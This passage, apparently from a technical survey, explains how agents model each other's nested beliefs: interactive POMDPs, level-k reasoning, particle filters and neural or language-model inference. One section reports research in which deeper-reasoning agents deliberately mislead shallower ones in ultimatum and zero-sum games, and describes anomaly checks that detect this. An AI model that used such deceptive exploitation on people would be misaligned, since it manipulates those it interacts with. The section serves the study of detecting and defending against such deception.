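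Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi credit the economist Ken Binmore with pointing out in 1990 that an agent that is a program may act suboptimally when it meets others. Nachbar and Zame proved this in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996). Earlier work had used very simple machines called finite automata. Every strategy that a finite automaton can carry out has a best reply that another can carry out, but there may be no finite automaton that can find that reply. Nachbar and Zame showed that Turing machines, the most powerful standard model of computation, do not solve this problem. In many repeated games, some strategies that a Turing machine can carry out have no best reply that any Turing machine can carry out. These games include the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains in any one round by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate.

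Beliefs themselves have a related limit, however they are computed. Brandenburger and Keisler's *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* calls a person's strongest belief, the one that implies all their others, an "assumption". The paper first recalls a counting argument. Suppose Bob has three possible states of mind. Ann can consider any non-empty combination of them possible, which gives seven assumptions about Bob, so she needs at least seven states of mind to have one for each. Bob then needs at least 127 to cover every assumption about Ann, which means Ann needs more again, and so on without end.

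Their main theorem shows that something is missing even if Ann and Bob consider only statements in first-order logic, a standard formal language. The statement "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong" leads to a contradiction. If Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, then in her view he has assumed something true, so she does not believe that he is wrong. If she doesn't believe that his assumption is wrong, then in her view he has assumed something false, so she does believe it.

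Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this kind of impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and cite Brandenburger's 2002 survey *The Power of Paradox*, which ends with an earlier version of the impossibility result. Infinitely nested beliefs remain possible under this result, and Brandenburger and Keisler even construct models with no gaps for a language that lacks negation. But a modeller who wants a rich language has to leave out some states of mind. A finitely nested interactive POMDP leaves out, for each agent, every model of the other at the agent's own level or above.

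### When the truth starts with a probability of zero

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found a condition under which players with incomplete knowledge of each other still learn to predict each other. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) restates it for agents in an infinitely repeated game. An agent's prior contains a "grain of truth" if it assigns positive probability to the strategy the other agent is actually using. If both priors do, and both agents act optimally on their beliefs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The probability can be tiny but not zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the evidence, so a strategy that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes.

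A level-2 Alice considers Bobs at levels 0 and 1. If Bob is also at level 2, she assigns the true model of him a probability of zero, and nothing he does can raise it. Bob makes the same mistake about her. When their levels differ, only the shallower agent is necessarily wrong. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi hoped that Kalai and Lehrer's result would carry over to interactive POMDPs in some approximate form, but left the question open.

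Adding hypotheses is a hard way to repair this. Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in their set cooperates until some round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is itself in the set, so two players who consider only these strategies each have a grain of truth. This changes when the set also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player who has defected against tit-for-tat may gain by returning to cooperation, which no strategy in the original set does, and the best reply is no longer in the enlarged set. Adding that reply may in turn require adding another. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. An agent in an interactive POMDP is likewise always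 one level above the agents it can represent.

### What the bottom level decides

The usual remedy is to accept the gap, fix a level and end with a level-0 agent that treats others as noise or follows a simple rule. The rule then affects every prediction above it. In the hiding game, suppose that a level-0 Alice always looks in the cabinet and a level-0 Bob always hides the apple there. If each agent assumes that the other is exactly one level lower, the choices are:

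| Level | Alice looks in | Bob hides the apple in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cabinet | cabinet |
| 1 | cabinet | fridge |
| 2 | fridge | fridge |
| 3 | fridge | cabinet |
| 4 | cabinet | cabinet |

The pattern repeats every four levels. If the level-0 agents prefer the fridge instead, every entry in the table flips. If they choose at random, neither a level-1 agent nor any agent above it has a reason to prefer either place. Assuming the wrong level does not always lead to a wrong prediction, because a level-4 Alice looks in the same place as a level-0 Alice.

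The level-0 rule can determine whether an observer interprets an action as helping or hindering. Suppose the observer knows that Bob is at level 1, but not whether he wants Alice to find the apple, and thinks that a level-0 Alice looks in the cabinet with probability 0.6. Under the softmax choice rule with $\beta = 5$, a hinderer puts the apple in the fridge with probability 0.73 and a helper with probability 0.27. Bob puts it in the fridge, so with equal priors the observer is 73 per cent sure that he is hindering. If the level-0 Alice instead looked in the fridge with probability 0.6, the observer would be 73 per cent sure that he was helping.

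The effect of the modeller's guess about level 0 can grow or shrink at higher levels. With $\beta = 5$, the lean of 0.6 becomes 0.73 for a hindering Bob at level 1, 0.91 for Alice at level 2 and 0.98 for Bob at level 3. With $\beta = 1$, the same lean shrinks to 0.55, 0.52 and 0.51 at the same levels. The guess therefore matters more when the modeller assumes very reliable agents.

*A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* lets higher-level agents respond either to the level immediately below, as in the table, or to a mixture of all lower levels, weighted by how common they think each one is. These two methods can lead to different actions. With a Poisson distribution of levels that has a mean of 1.5, a level-3 Bob thinks that Alice is at level 0 with probability 0.28, level 1 with 0.41 and level 2 with 0.31. He therefore expects her to look in the cabinet with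 probability 0.69 and hides the apple in the fridge, whereas in the table he hides it in the cabinet.

The framework stays computable partly through two simplifications. Every agent sees the physical state, and an agent facing a mixture of opponent levels calculates each action's value separately for each level, as if it knew the level, then averages the results. This average leaves out any benefit an action would have from revealing the opponent's level. The framework also still needs a rule for level-0 agents, and the paper contains no experiments.

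### Ways to avoid choosing a bottom level

A Nash equilibrium needs no level 0. In the hiding game, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose between the two places with equal probability, so that neither can gain by thinking harder. But an observer who assumes equilibrium learns nothing from Bob's choice, since he is equally likely to use either place. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, also object that it is unclear why players who start with their own beliefs should learn to play any particular equilibrium.

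Another approach keeps the infinite nesting but restricts how beliefs can arise. Zettlemoyer, Milch and Kaelbling's 2008 algorithm tracks infinitely nested beliefs by storing a finite representation from which it can generate them. The tiger game shows how a finite representation can be enough. Suppose it is common knowledge that both players listened once and that each growl is 85 per cent reliable. The tiger's position and the two growls have only eight possible combinations, and their probabilities determine every nested belief. A player who heard a growl from the left assigns 0.85 to the tiger being there. She expects the other player's probability to be 0.67, expects him to expect hers to be 0.58, and so on towards one half. This only works because both players know how the other's beliefs arose. Even after tracking these beliefs, an agent still has to decide what to do.

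Reflective oracles remove the limit on nesting for a much wider class of agents. An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not settle by itself. A program can query the oracle about whether another program, which may use the same oracle, will output 1 with a probability above some number $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

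That last rule resolves the paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is when the rule allows a random answer. In the hiding game, Alice and Bob can consult the oracle about each other in the same way.

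Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best replies to beliefs about the class. They showed that agents can approach equilibrium even if they have to learn the rules of the game as well as each other's strategies. The agents need to explore, because an agent that always does what looks best may forever avoid an action that looks risky and never find out that it is safe. They explore by Thompson sampling, in which each agent draws one possible environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were real, and then draws again. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, write that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they give a proof for ordinary Bayesian players in known repeated games.

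These results have to avoid the assumptions behind earlier impossibility proofs. In one, Foster and Young add a tiny random amount to every payoff. Alice has a reason to choose at random only if both places are worth exactly the same to her, and after the change they almost never are. So neither player randomises, and either they fail to predict each other or one of them passes up a sure win. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class of strategies is countable, so arbitrary changes of this kind fall outside it, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to produce an exact tie. The solution therefore depends on ties that real payoffs would rarely produce.

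*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that also predict their own actions. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. If it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it cooperates because it expects the copy to match its choice. In a Nash equilibrium, both would defect. Meulemans and colleagues say that these idealised agents achieve theory of mind of infinite order.

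No computer can run a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues proved that a program can approximate one more and more closely, but no one can tell at any point how close the approximation is. The players must also share the same oracle, which determines how their beliefs about each other fit together, and this is a strong assumption to make about two people in a living room. An observer who wants actual probabilities therefore has to use a finite number of levels.

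### How a deeper agent exploits a shallower one

A deeper agent can simulate a shallower one and choose actions that will mislead it. In the study of buyers and sellers by Schulz, Alon and colleagues, deeper buyers fake interest in an item they don't want so that the seller offers the one they do want at a lower price.

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) examines the problem in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way; otherwise, both get nothing. The players' interests conflict only partly, because both lose if they cannot agree.

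The receiver is at level 1 and considers three kinds of level-0 sender. One makes random offers. The other two want to keep at least 0.1 and 0.5 of the money, respectively. They start with a low offer and raise it when the receiver refuses, so the receiver does well by refusing until their offers stop improving. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so the receiver accepts whatever that sender offers.

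A level-2 sender exploits this by posing as random. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a level-0 sender that wanted to keep the money would hardly ever make. Suppose such a sender opens with half the money once in 200 games. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers equally often, so a single offer of half the money multiplies the odds of a random sender over that alternative by about 18. The level-2 sender then cuts its offers sharply, but the receiver believes throughout the game that the sender is random and keeps accepting. The sender keeps 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expects, depending on the sender's threshold.

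The receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly, but the rule only compares hypotheses with one another. It doesn't test whether any of them describes the evidence well. A random sender is as likely to make 11 low offers in a row as any other particular sequence, so the receiver doesn't reject the hypothesis that the sender is random, even though the offers look nothing like a typical random sequence. For the same reason, an outside observer can become confident in a wrong answer if the right hypothesis isn't among those being considered.

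### Checking whether any hypothesis fits

Alon and colleagues' remedy, the aleph-IPOMDP, adds two checks to the belief update. The agent applies both to every type of opponent it can represent.

The first check compares the opponent's behaviour with what that type would typically do. If the type's choices don't depend on the past, the agent compares how often each action has occurred with how often it should have. Otherwise, it simulates many sequences of actions by that type and compresses each one with gzip, a file-compression program. It then compresses the real sequence and checks whether it shrinks by a usual amount for that type, since repetitive offers, for example, shrink more than random ones.

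The second check compares rewards. The agent simulates the total reward it would have received by now against that type, and checks whether its actual total is within the expected range. A deceiver can imitate one type's actions for a while, but to benefit, it must eventually leave its victim with less reward than that type would have.

If a type fails either check, the agent rules it out for the rest of the game. Once it has ruled out every type, the agent concludes that its model doesn't cover its opponent and stops acting on its beliefs. In the ultimatum game, it then refuses all further offers, so both players get nothing. A sender that reasons at a deeper level than the agent can simulate it and foresee the refusal, so the threat alone may restrain the sender.

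In simulations, the level-2 sender still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and give away more in total. With one setting of the checks, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. Even so, the sender eventually repeated itself too much and triggered the refusal.

A fairer split did not always leave the receiver better off. Alon and colleagues tried five settings for each check, and some combinations cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with the unprotected game. Under strict settings, the receiver also mistook truly random senders for deceivers and ended games from which it was profiting. The sender that wanted to keep at least half the money took part only when the settings were lenient. No combination was best against all three opponents.

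The second test was a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The game uses one of two payoff tables, chosen at random. One player chooses a row and may know which table is in use, while the other chooses a column and never knows. Each table entry is the amount the row player wins from the column player, and both players learn their totals only at the end.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
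|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A level-0 row player knows which table is in use and expects the column player to choose at random. In table 1, the top row is then worth 2 on average and the bottom row 0.67, so it plays the top row. In table 2, it plays the bottom row. A level-1 column player infers the table from this choice and picks the column where it loses nothing. In table 1, a level-2 row player misleads the column player by starting with the bottom row. The column player concludes that they are using table 2 and picks the left-hand column, and the row player wins 4. The average gap between the two players' rewards was 7 points. A level-3 column player anticipates the deception and picks the right-hand column, so the row player loses 2.

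Alon and colleagues then gave the level-2 row player the aleph mechanism. The player's rewards stay hidden until the end, but it notices that no column player it can represent would keep choosing the right-hand column. It switches to the row whose worst outcome is least bad. In table 1, this is the top row, where it can't lose and which an honest player would have chosen anyway. The column player's best reply is the middle column, so the deceiver and the player who was exploiting its deception both get 0.

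In both games, the shallower agent is right about everything except the other's level. Outside a simulation, behaviour may fail the checks because the prior was slightly off, or because the opponent made a mistake or was more generous than expected. Permanent retaliation is a harsh response to a mistake, and Alon and colleagues suggest that an oversensitive check could produce something like paranoia. A deeper agent that knows the checks' settings can also work out exactly how much it can take without failing them. When it does fail them, the shallower agent knows that all its hypotheses about the opponent were wrong, but it has no better idea of what the opponent wants.

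## How can nested beliefs be computed in practice?

Fixing the nesting level makes the computations in an interactive POMDP finite, but they can still take far too long. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi estimate that if an agent considers at most $M$ models of the other agent at each level, a level-$l$ agent has to solve on the order of $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, an agent solves about 10 POMDPs at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3, because each added level multiplies the number of models by ten.

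Solving just one of those POMDPs is PSPACE-hard, even for a limited number of steps. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for all of those problems. One difficulty is that the number of possible futures grows quickly with each turn. In the two-player tiger game, a player has three actions and six possible observations (two growls, each with one of two creaks or silence). From that player's point of view, one turn can go 18 ways, two turns 324 ways, and three turns 5,832 ways.

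Adding a level therefore multiplies the number of problems, and adding a turn makes every problem bigger. Doshi, Zeng and Chen point out in *Graphical Models for Interactive POMDPs* that the number of candidate models also grows exponentially with the number of turns, because the other agent's belief can change differently after each possible action and observation. Most remedies help with the growth from added levels or the growth from added turns, but not both.

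### Sampling the other agent's beliefs

A particle filter replaces a probability distribution with a list of samples, called particles. If a lone player has no idea where the tiger is, the filter might start with 500 particles that have the tiger on the left and 500 that have it on the right. After a growl from the left, it gives each tiger-left particle a weight of 0.85 and each tiger-right particle a weight of 0.15. It then draws 1,000 new particles in proportion to these weights, and about 850 of them have the tiger on the left.

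*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* extends this method to nested beliefs. In the interactive particle filter, each particle is a whole interactive state, so it contains a physical state and a model of the other agent. If the other agent is at level 1 or higher, its belief is another list of particles. An update has three steps:

1. Propagate: for each particle, solve the other agent's planning problem, draw one of its best actions, and draw the next physical state. Then make one copy of the particle for each observation the other agent might have made, and update its belief in that copy. If its belief is a list of particles, run the whole procedure on that list, one level down.
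2. Weight: multiply the probability of the other agent's observation by the probability of what the first agent itself observed.
3. Resample: draw as many particles as there were at the start, in proportion to their weights.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz work through the tiger game with two particles. The tiger is on the left in one and on the right in the other. In both, $j$ considers the two sides equally likely. As in the earlier example, player $i$ listens and hears a growl from the left and no creak. Since $j$ must have listened too and may have heard a growl from either side, the two particles become four. Their weights are 0.65 and 0.11 with the tiger on the left, and 0.02 and 0.11 with it on the right. Once rescaled, these weights match the exact update.

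The error comes from resampling. If the filter now draws two particles from the four, there is a 72 per cent chance that both have the tiger on the left. Player $i$ would then be certain that the tiger is on the left, and no growl could change that belief until somebody opened a door. With 1,000 particles, the share with the tiger on the left would usually be within about one or two percentage points of the correct 85 per cent.

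Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz compared the filter with a method that lays a regular grid over all possible beliefs. The table gives the average time for one belief update in the tiger game, with 1,000 particles or grid points, on a desktop computer from the 2000s.

| Level of the agent | Particle filter | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 seconds | 1 minute 25 seconds |
| 2 | 11 minutes 41 seconds | 77 minutes 3 seconds |

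The filter is much faster than the grid, but it takes about 2,000 times as long at level 2 as at level 1, a ratio that faster computers since then do not change. The filter uses the same number of particles at every level, and these numbers multiply, so 1,000 particles at level 1 become a million at level 2 and would become a billion at level 3. Level-2 beliefs also needed considerably more particles to reach a similar accuracy. In a larger problem, where a drone searched for a moving target in a three-by-three grid of sectors, a level-2 update with only 200 particles took 11 minutes, and the grid method could not compute the update at all.

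At level 1, the reward an agent can lose by using samples is bounded. The part of the bound that depends on sampling shrinks with the square root of the number of particles, so halving it takes four times as many. The bound is very loose. For two turns of the tiger game with 100 particles, it is 64.73, while the largest loss Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz observed was 5.61. They found no useful bound for higher levels, where a small error in the estimate of $j$'s belief can change what $i$ expects $j$ to do. For example, if the filter puts $j$'s probability at 0.91 instead of 0.89 on the last turn, $i$ will expect $j$ to open a door when $j$ is going to listen.

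A faster version of the filter samples one observation for the other agent instead of copying the particle for every possible observation. With few particles, it can lose the beliefs that follow from unlikely observations. This would be a serious problem for an observer judging Bob, because a helper who locks away the wrong item may have seen something unusual and misleading.

### Searching fewer futures

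Particles reduce the memory and computation needed to store and update beliefs, but the agent still has to plan. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) describes planning against modelled agents as a search through a tree with two alternating types of node. The agent picks the action with the highest value at the first type, and at the second it averages over what may happen next, given that action and its models of the others. The search stops after a fixed number of steps and estimates the value of each final position. The agent can therefore choose badly if an estimate is poor or if a reward lies just beyond the last step.

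Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz make the tree smaller by sampling observations. The agent still considers all its actions, but after each one it follows only a few observations, drawn according to their probability. In the tiger game, following two observations instead of six would reduce the number of ways three turns could go from 5,832 to 216. However, the agent may have no plan for a rare observation that matters, such as a creak when it was almost sure that the other player would listen.

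To predict what the other agent will do, the first agent must also search the other's tree, so Ng, Boakye and colleagues prune both trees in *Bayes-Adaptive Interactive POMDPs*. They needed to save computation because their agents also learn how the world works, by counting how often each event has followed each action. These counts become part of the hidden state. For a two-player tiger game with six possible observations, their formula gives up to 36 million combinations of physical states and observation counts after ten turns. They extended the interactive particle filter to sample from these combinations. An agent that learned this way earned more reward than one that started with the same assumptions and never updated them. Their experiments used only one level of nesting.

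### Merging models that lead to the same actions

Suppose that $j$ is on its last turn of the tiger game, and $i$ wants to predict what it will do. $j$ could assign any of infinitely many probabilities to the tiger being on the left, and each gives $i$ a different model of $j$. But $j$ listens at every probability between 0.1 and 0.9, opens the left door below that range and opens the right door above it. For each position of the tiger, $i$ can therefore merge these models into three, one for each action, and add up the probabilities of the models it merges without changing its predictions.

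Models are called behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour over all the remaining turns. Suppose $j$ has two turns left and its probability that the tiger is behind the left door is either 0.5 or 0.85. It listens in both cases. If it then hears a growl from the left, the first probability rises to 0.85 and $j$ listens again, while the second rises to 0.97 and $j$ opens the right door. The two models are therefore equivalent for one turn but not for two. As the horizon grows, fewer models can generally be merged, and finding out which ones are equivalent requires solving them first.

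Doshi and colleagues avoid some of this work by assuming that similar beliefs probably lead to similar behaviour. They sort the models into clusters of nearby beliefs and keep a fixed number of representatives. They repeat this at each turn, so the number of models does not grow with the horizon. The interactive particle filter does not prevent this growth when the agent expands its models over many turns.

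However, the distance between two beliefs is an imperfect guide to whether they lead to the same action. In the one-turn game, the beliefs 0.15 and 0.85 lead to the same action, but 0.89 and 0.91 lead to different ones. Doshi and colleagues derive a bound on the resulting error and report good results in the tiger game and a machine-maintenance problem. Even exact merging discards differences in belief that do not affect behaviour, which is a drawback for someone who wants to know what $j$ believes.

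*Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) uses a related idea for large groups. If an outcome depends only on how many agents take each action, the planner does not need to track who does what. When 100 protesters each choose between two actions, there are about $10^{30}$ possible combinations, but only 101 possible counts of how many choose the first action. With a few protesters, this method found policies with the same expected reward as an ordinary interactive POMDP in much less time. It scaled to more than 1,000 agents, though it never planned more than four steps ahead. Because it treats similar agents as interchangeable, it would not help an observer identify which protester is hindering the others.

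### Writing nested reasoning as a program

A probabilistic program makes random choices, so running it many times produces samples from a model. One program can call another, so nested programs are a natural way to represent one agent's reasoning about another's reasoning. *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate, 2018) uses them to model a chase on a map of Bremen. A chaser tries to get a runner into view but does not know where the runner started or is going. Buildings block the chaser's view, and the agents move freely instead of from square to square.

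The chaser is at level 2. At each step, it simulates $K$ paths it could take and, for each, $L$ paths for a level-1 runner. The runner's program simulates a level-0 chaser, who heads for a random place. The program then favours paths that keep the runner out of this chaser's sight. Seaman and colleagues also tested simpler agents, with 50 runs for each pairing. The table shows how often the chaser detected the runner.

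| | Level-0 runner | Level-1 runner |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 chaser | 98% | 36% |
| Level-2 chaser | 98% | 56% |

The level-2 chaser did just as well against a level-0 runner, although it wrongly assumed the runner was avoiding it. Its advantage against the level-1 runner was 28 detections to 18, only slightly more than chance might produce with so few runs.

Seaman and colleagues also studied how to divide a fixed total of 2,048 imagined runner paths among the chaser's own imagined paths. The estimates generally became steadier when the chaser imagined fewer paths of its own and more runner paths for each, but they became less reliable again when it considered only 16 of its own. These tests alone required just over four million calls to the path-planning program.

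The method uses a shortcut to score the chaser's paths. If the runner would be visible for $T$ time steps, the chaser gives its path a weight of $e^{\alpha T}$, then averages this weight over the imagined runners. An agent that follows the softmax choice rule would average $T$ first and then take the exponential. Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and that one path would keep the runner in view for 5 steps for certain, while another would do so for either 8 steps or none, with equal probability. The second path has the lower average, 4 steps, but the shortcut gives it ten times the weight of the first. The shortcut makes the sampling method valid for any number of imagined runners, but it also makes the chaser take more risks than the softmax rule would, so an observer who used this model could misinterpret a cautious person's behaviour.

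The same step is easy to get wrong by accident, as in the example of Zoe, who wants to meet Ali at a bar. Suppose that there are two bars, that Zoe thinks Ali will choose the first with a probability of 0.7, and that meeting him is worth 10 to her. Under the softmax choice rule with $\beta = 1$, she goes to the first bar with probability

$$\frac{e^{7}}{e^{7}+e^{3}} \approx 0.98,$$

and they meet with a probability of 0.69. The faulty program from the earlier example, which favours matching choices directly, sends her to the first bar only 70 per cent of the time.

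Chandra and colleagues describe a programming language called memo that prevents this mistake. Each random choice in a memo program belongs to a particular agent. The statement "chooses" represents an agent's choice, "thinks" contains the agent's own model of another agent, and "observes" updates a belief by Bayes' rule. If the modeller makes Zoe's choice depend directly on where Ali is, instead of on where she expects him to be, memo rejects the program before running it. WebPPL, a general language for probabilistic programs, runs the equivalent program and returns a wrong answer.

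In memo, modellers can nest "thinks" statements to any depth. The program can run on graphics processors, which do many calculations at once, so each level is faster to compute, but every additional level still adds another set of possibilities to consider. Modellers can only write models that fit memo's built-in assumptions about minds. Chandra and colleagues regard this restriction as an advantage, and propose memo itself as a formal model of an adult's theory of mind.

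### Training networks to suggest hypotheses

The methods so far spend much of their time on hypotheses that turn out to be wrong. In *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, Jha and colleagues train neural networks to suggest a few promising hypotheses and then use planning to check them. Training takes a lot of computation, but it happens in advance, and the networks can then be reused.

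Their first test resembles the story of Alice and Bob. Ten coloured blocks lie on a 20-by-20 grid. Alice wants to put two particular blocks next to each other, and Bob wants to help or hinder her. Both can see the whole grid, but neither knows the other's goal. At every step, an observer has to infer whether Bob is helping. Alice is at level 0, Bob is at level 1, and the observer is at level 2. The 45 possible pairs of blocks and two possible goals for Bob give 90 joint hypotheses. Ullman and colleagues' original experiments on helping and hindering had only a handful.

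Jha and colleagues train a recognition network for each level of nesting, starting with the lowest. They first simulate Alice on her own and train a network that takes her movements as input and assigns a probability to each of her possible goals. They then simulate Bob interacting with Alice to produce training data for the next level. The network for one level speeds up the simulations that produce the data for the level above.

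When the observer watches a new episode, it draws a few hypotheses from the network's probabilities, written $q$. It then solves the planning problem for each hypothesis $h$ and gives it a weight of

$$w(h) = \frac{P(h)\,P(\text{actions}\mid h)}{q(h\mid \text{actions})}.$$

The numerator is the usual Bayesian calculation, and the denominator corrects for how often the network generates each hypothesis. Suppose two hypotheses have equal priors and explain the actions equally well, but the network generates the first with a probability of 0.5 and the second with 0.1. Out of ten draws, the first will appear about five times and the second about once. Each appearance of the second counts five times as much, so on average the two have the same total weight. The planning model therefore determines which hypothesis is more probable, provided that the network generates it at all.

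Jha and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated episodes. In this domain, the network generated hypotheses only about Alice's goals, and the observer always considered both of Bob's possible goals. With just 6 particles, the method was about as accurate as exact inference, which needs all 90. It was much less accurate when it drew hypotheses at random instead of from the network. ToMnet, a neural network trained to infer Bob's goal directly, also did poorly, and it improved more slowly when given more of an episode.

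The network's top guess about Alice's goal was right only about 17 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for random guessing. The method still worked well, partly because the network only has to put the right goal on a short list. If it gave the true goal a probability of 0.17, six independent draws would include that goal with a probability of 0.67, compared with 0.13 for random draws. The method also draws new hypotheses at every step, instead of updating the old ones as a particle filter would, so its suggestions improve as the agents reveal more.

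Using more particles did not make the method's best guess more accurate, but it did improve its uncertainty estimates. In one episode, Bob picks up a block that Alice needs. He might be bringing it to her or taking it away, so the observer becomes less sure that he is hindering her. It becomes more sure again as he moves off with the block. An observer with too few particles can miss an alternative explanation and be overconfident.

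The second test involves beliefs as well as goals. Three cars approach a crossing, and each driver wants to turn left, turn right or go straight on. Buildings and other cars block part of each driver's view. Drivers can accelerate, brake, steer or honk, and they honk if they infer that someone has not noticed a nearby car. The observer has to predict each driver's next action. With 9 particles, the method was about as accurate as exact inference with 72.

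ToMnet became less accurate as the cars approached each other, when the drivers had to respond to one another most closely, and it never correctly predicted that a driver would honk. In one episode, a green car is about to turn left in front of a red car. Jha and colleagues' method infers that the green driver thinks the red driver has not seen the green car, and correctly predicts that the green driver will honk. The training episodes had only three attentive drivers, but the method also did better than ToMnet with four cars, or with one driver who ignored the others.

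All the test episodes came from simulated agents that planned and made inferences as the method assumes, and Jha and colleagues tested no nesting deeper than level 2. The results show that the method can approximate exact inference with little computation, but not how well exact inference would describe real drivers. Each new domain needs its own simulator, planner and training data. In the systems in the next section, a language model does some of this work.

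### Networks without explicit beliefs

A network can also learn to act well among other agents without representing their beliefs in a readable form. IPOMDP-net (Han and Gmytrasiewicz, 2019) replaces the nested belief update with changes in a neural network's internal state, and the network is trained as a whole to choose good actions. Jha and colleagues object that such a system can produce actions for an agent with a given goal but can't infer the goal from the actions. It also doesn't estimate how uncertain an inference is.

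*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the levels but uses them only in training. Two cooks in a version of *Overcooked* have to make one of three dishes together without discussing which one. The level-0 cooks follow fixed, hand-written policies. Level-1 cooks learn by playing with level-0 cooks, and a level-2 cook learns by playing with level-1 cooks, whose policies no longer change. Part of the level-2 cook's network condenses everything that has happened into a list of numbers, which influences the cook's next action. The network never solves a model of its partner, so playing a game takes far less computation than running an interactive particle filter.

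Freezing the lower levels prevents the cooks from inventing private signals. When Biswas and colleagues trained two cooks together in the usual way, the pair always succeeded, but each cook succeeded in only 19 per cent of games with a new partner. The level-2 NestRL cook succeeded in 82 per cent of games with new level-1 partners, compared with 63 per cent for the same network trained only with level-0 cooks.

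NestRL's success seems to come mostly from its training method. Biswas and colleagues applied the method to five older network designs, and all five improved. One rose from 35 to 92 per cent, well above NestRL's own network. In a harder version, in which partners could make only some of the dishes, NestRL succeeded in 77 per cent of games and the older designs in 28 to 41 per cent. However, the older designs had only their original training in that test, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the network from that of the training.

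Twenty-five people also played with NestRL and with PACE, which was the best of the older methods under its original training. They delivered the dish in 79.6 per cent of games with NestRL and 52 per cent with PACE (p = 0.024). With NestRL, they tended to improve over the five games of a round, which suggests that the team was adapting.

The level-2 cook behaves in some ways as if it had beliefs about its partner. Level-1 cooks learn to wait and see which dish their partner is making, and the level-2 cook learns to commit first so that they can follow. When it does not know which dishes its partner can make, it picks up one ingredient of a dish and holds it. If the partner cannot make that dish, the level-2 cook switches to one the partner can make in 61 per cent of cases. An agent that solved an interactive POMDP might do the same to gain information. But the network's internal numbers do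 not show which dish it expects its partner to make, or how sure it is. In training, all its partners wanted the dish to succeed, and Biswas and colleagues leave partners with conflicting or hidden goals to future work.

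## Can a language model take the place of the planner?

Even when trained networks suggest the hypotheses, someone still has to write a planner for each new setting. This is hard for an ordinary home, which has hundreds of objects and people who can say anything. Since 2024, several research groups have used a language model instead. They describe each hypothesis in words, for example that Mary wants to keep John from the beer and thinks it is in the fridge. The language model estimates how likely Mary's next act or remark would be if the hypothesis were true. As before, Bayes' rule then uses these estimates to calculate how probable each hypothesis is.

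This works because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a sentence, such as "Mary walks to the fridge", gives the probability of the whole sentence. This probability can stand in for the policy $\pi(a \mid b,g)$ when the preceding text describes the situation, the belief and the goal.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason for replacing the planner with a language model. In its task, a person and a robot build a structure from coloured pieces, and each knows only how the structure should look from their own side. With a softmax choice rule, the robot might have to solve a separate decision problem for every view the person could have. A language model instead predicts what the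 person would do under each possible view, then compares the predictions with what the person did. For the robot's own moves, Mangalindan and colleagues kept a conventional program that rejects impossible placements, such as a piece with nothing underneath it.

### One person searching a home

The single-agent system that Jin and colleagues built for their household questions is called BIP-ALM, short for Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models. It first converts the video and text into symbolic statements, such as In(apple, fridge), and a list of actions. Each question has two possible answers, which BIP-ALM turns into two hypotheses about the person's goal $g$ and current belief $b$. It represents a belief as a list of places where the object might be. It then compares the hypotheses:

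$$\frac{P(g_1,b_1 \mid \text{evidence})}{P(g_2,b_2 \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid g_1,b_1)}{\pi(a_t \mid g_2,b_2)}\cdot\frac{P(b_1 \mid \hat b_{t-1},s_t)}{P(b_2 \mid \hat b_{t-1},s_t)}\cdot\prod_{\tau=1}^{t-1}\frac{\pi(a_\tau \mid g_1,\hat b_\tau)}{\pi(a_\tau \mid g_2,\hat b_\tau)}$$

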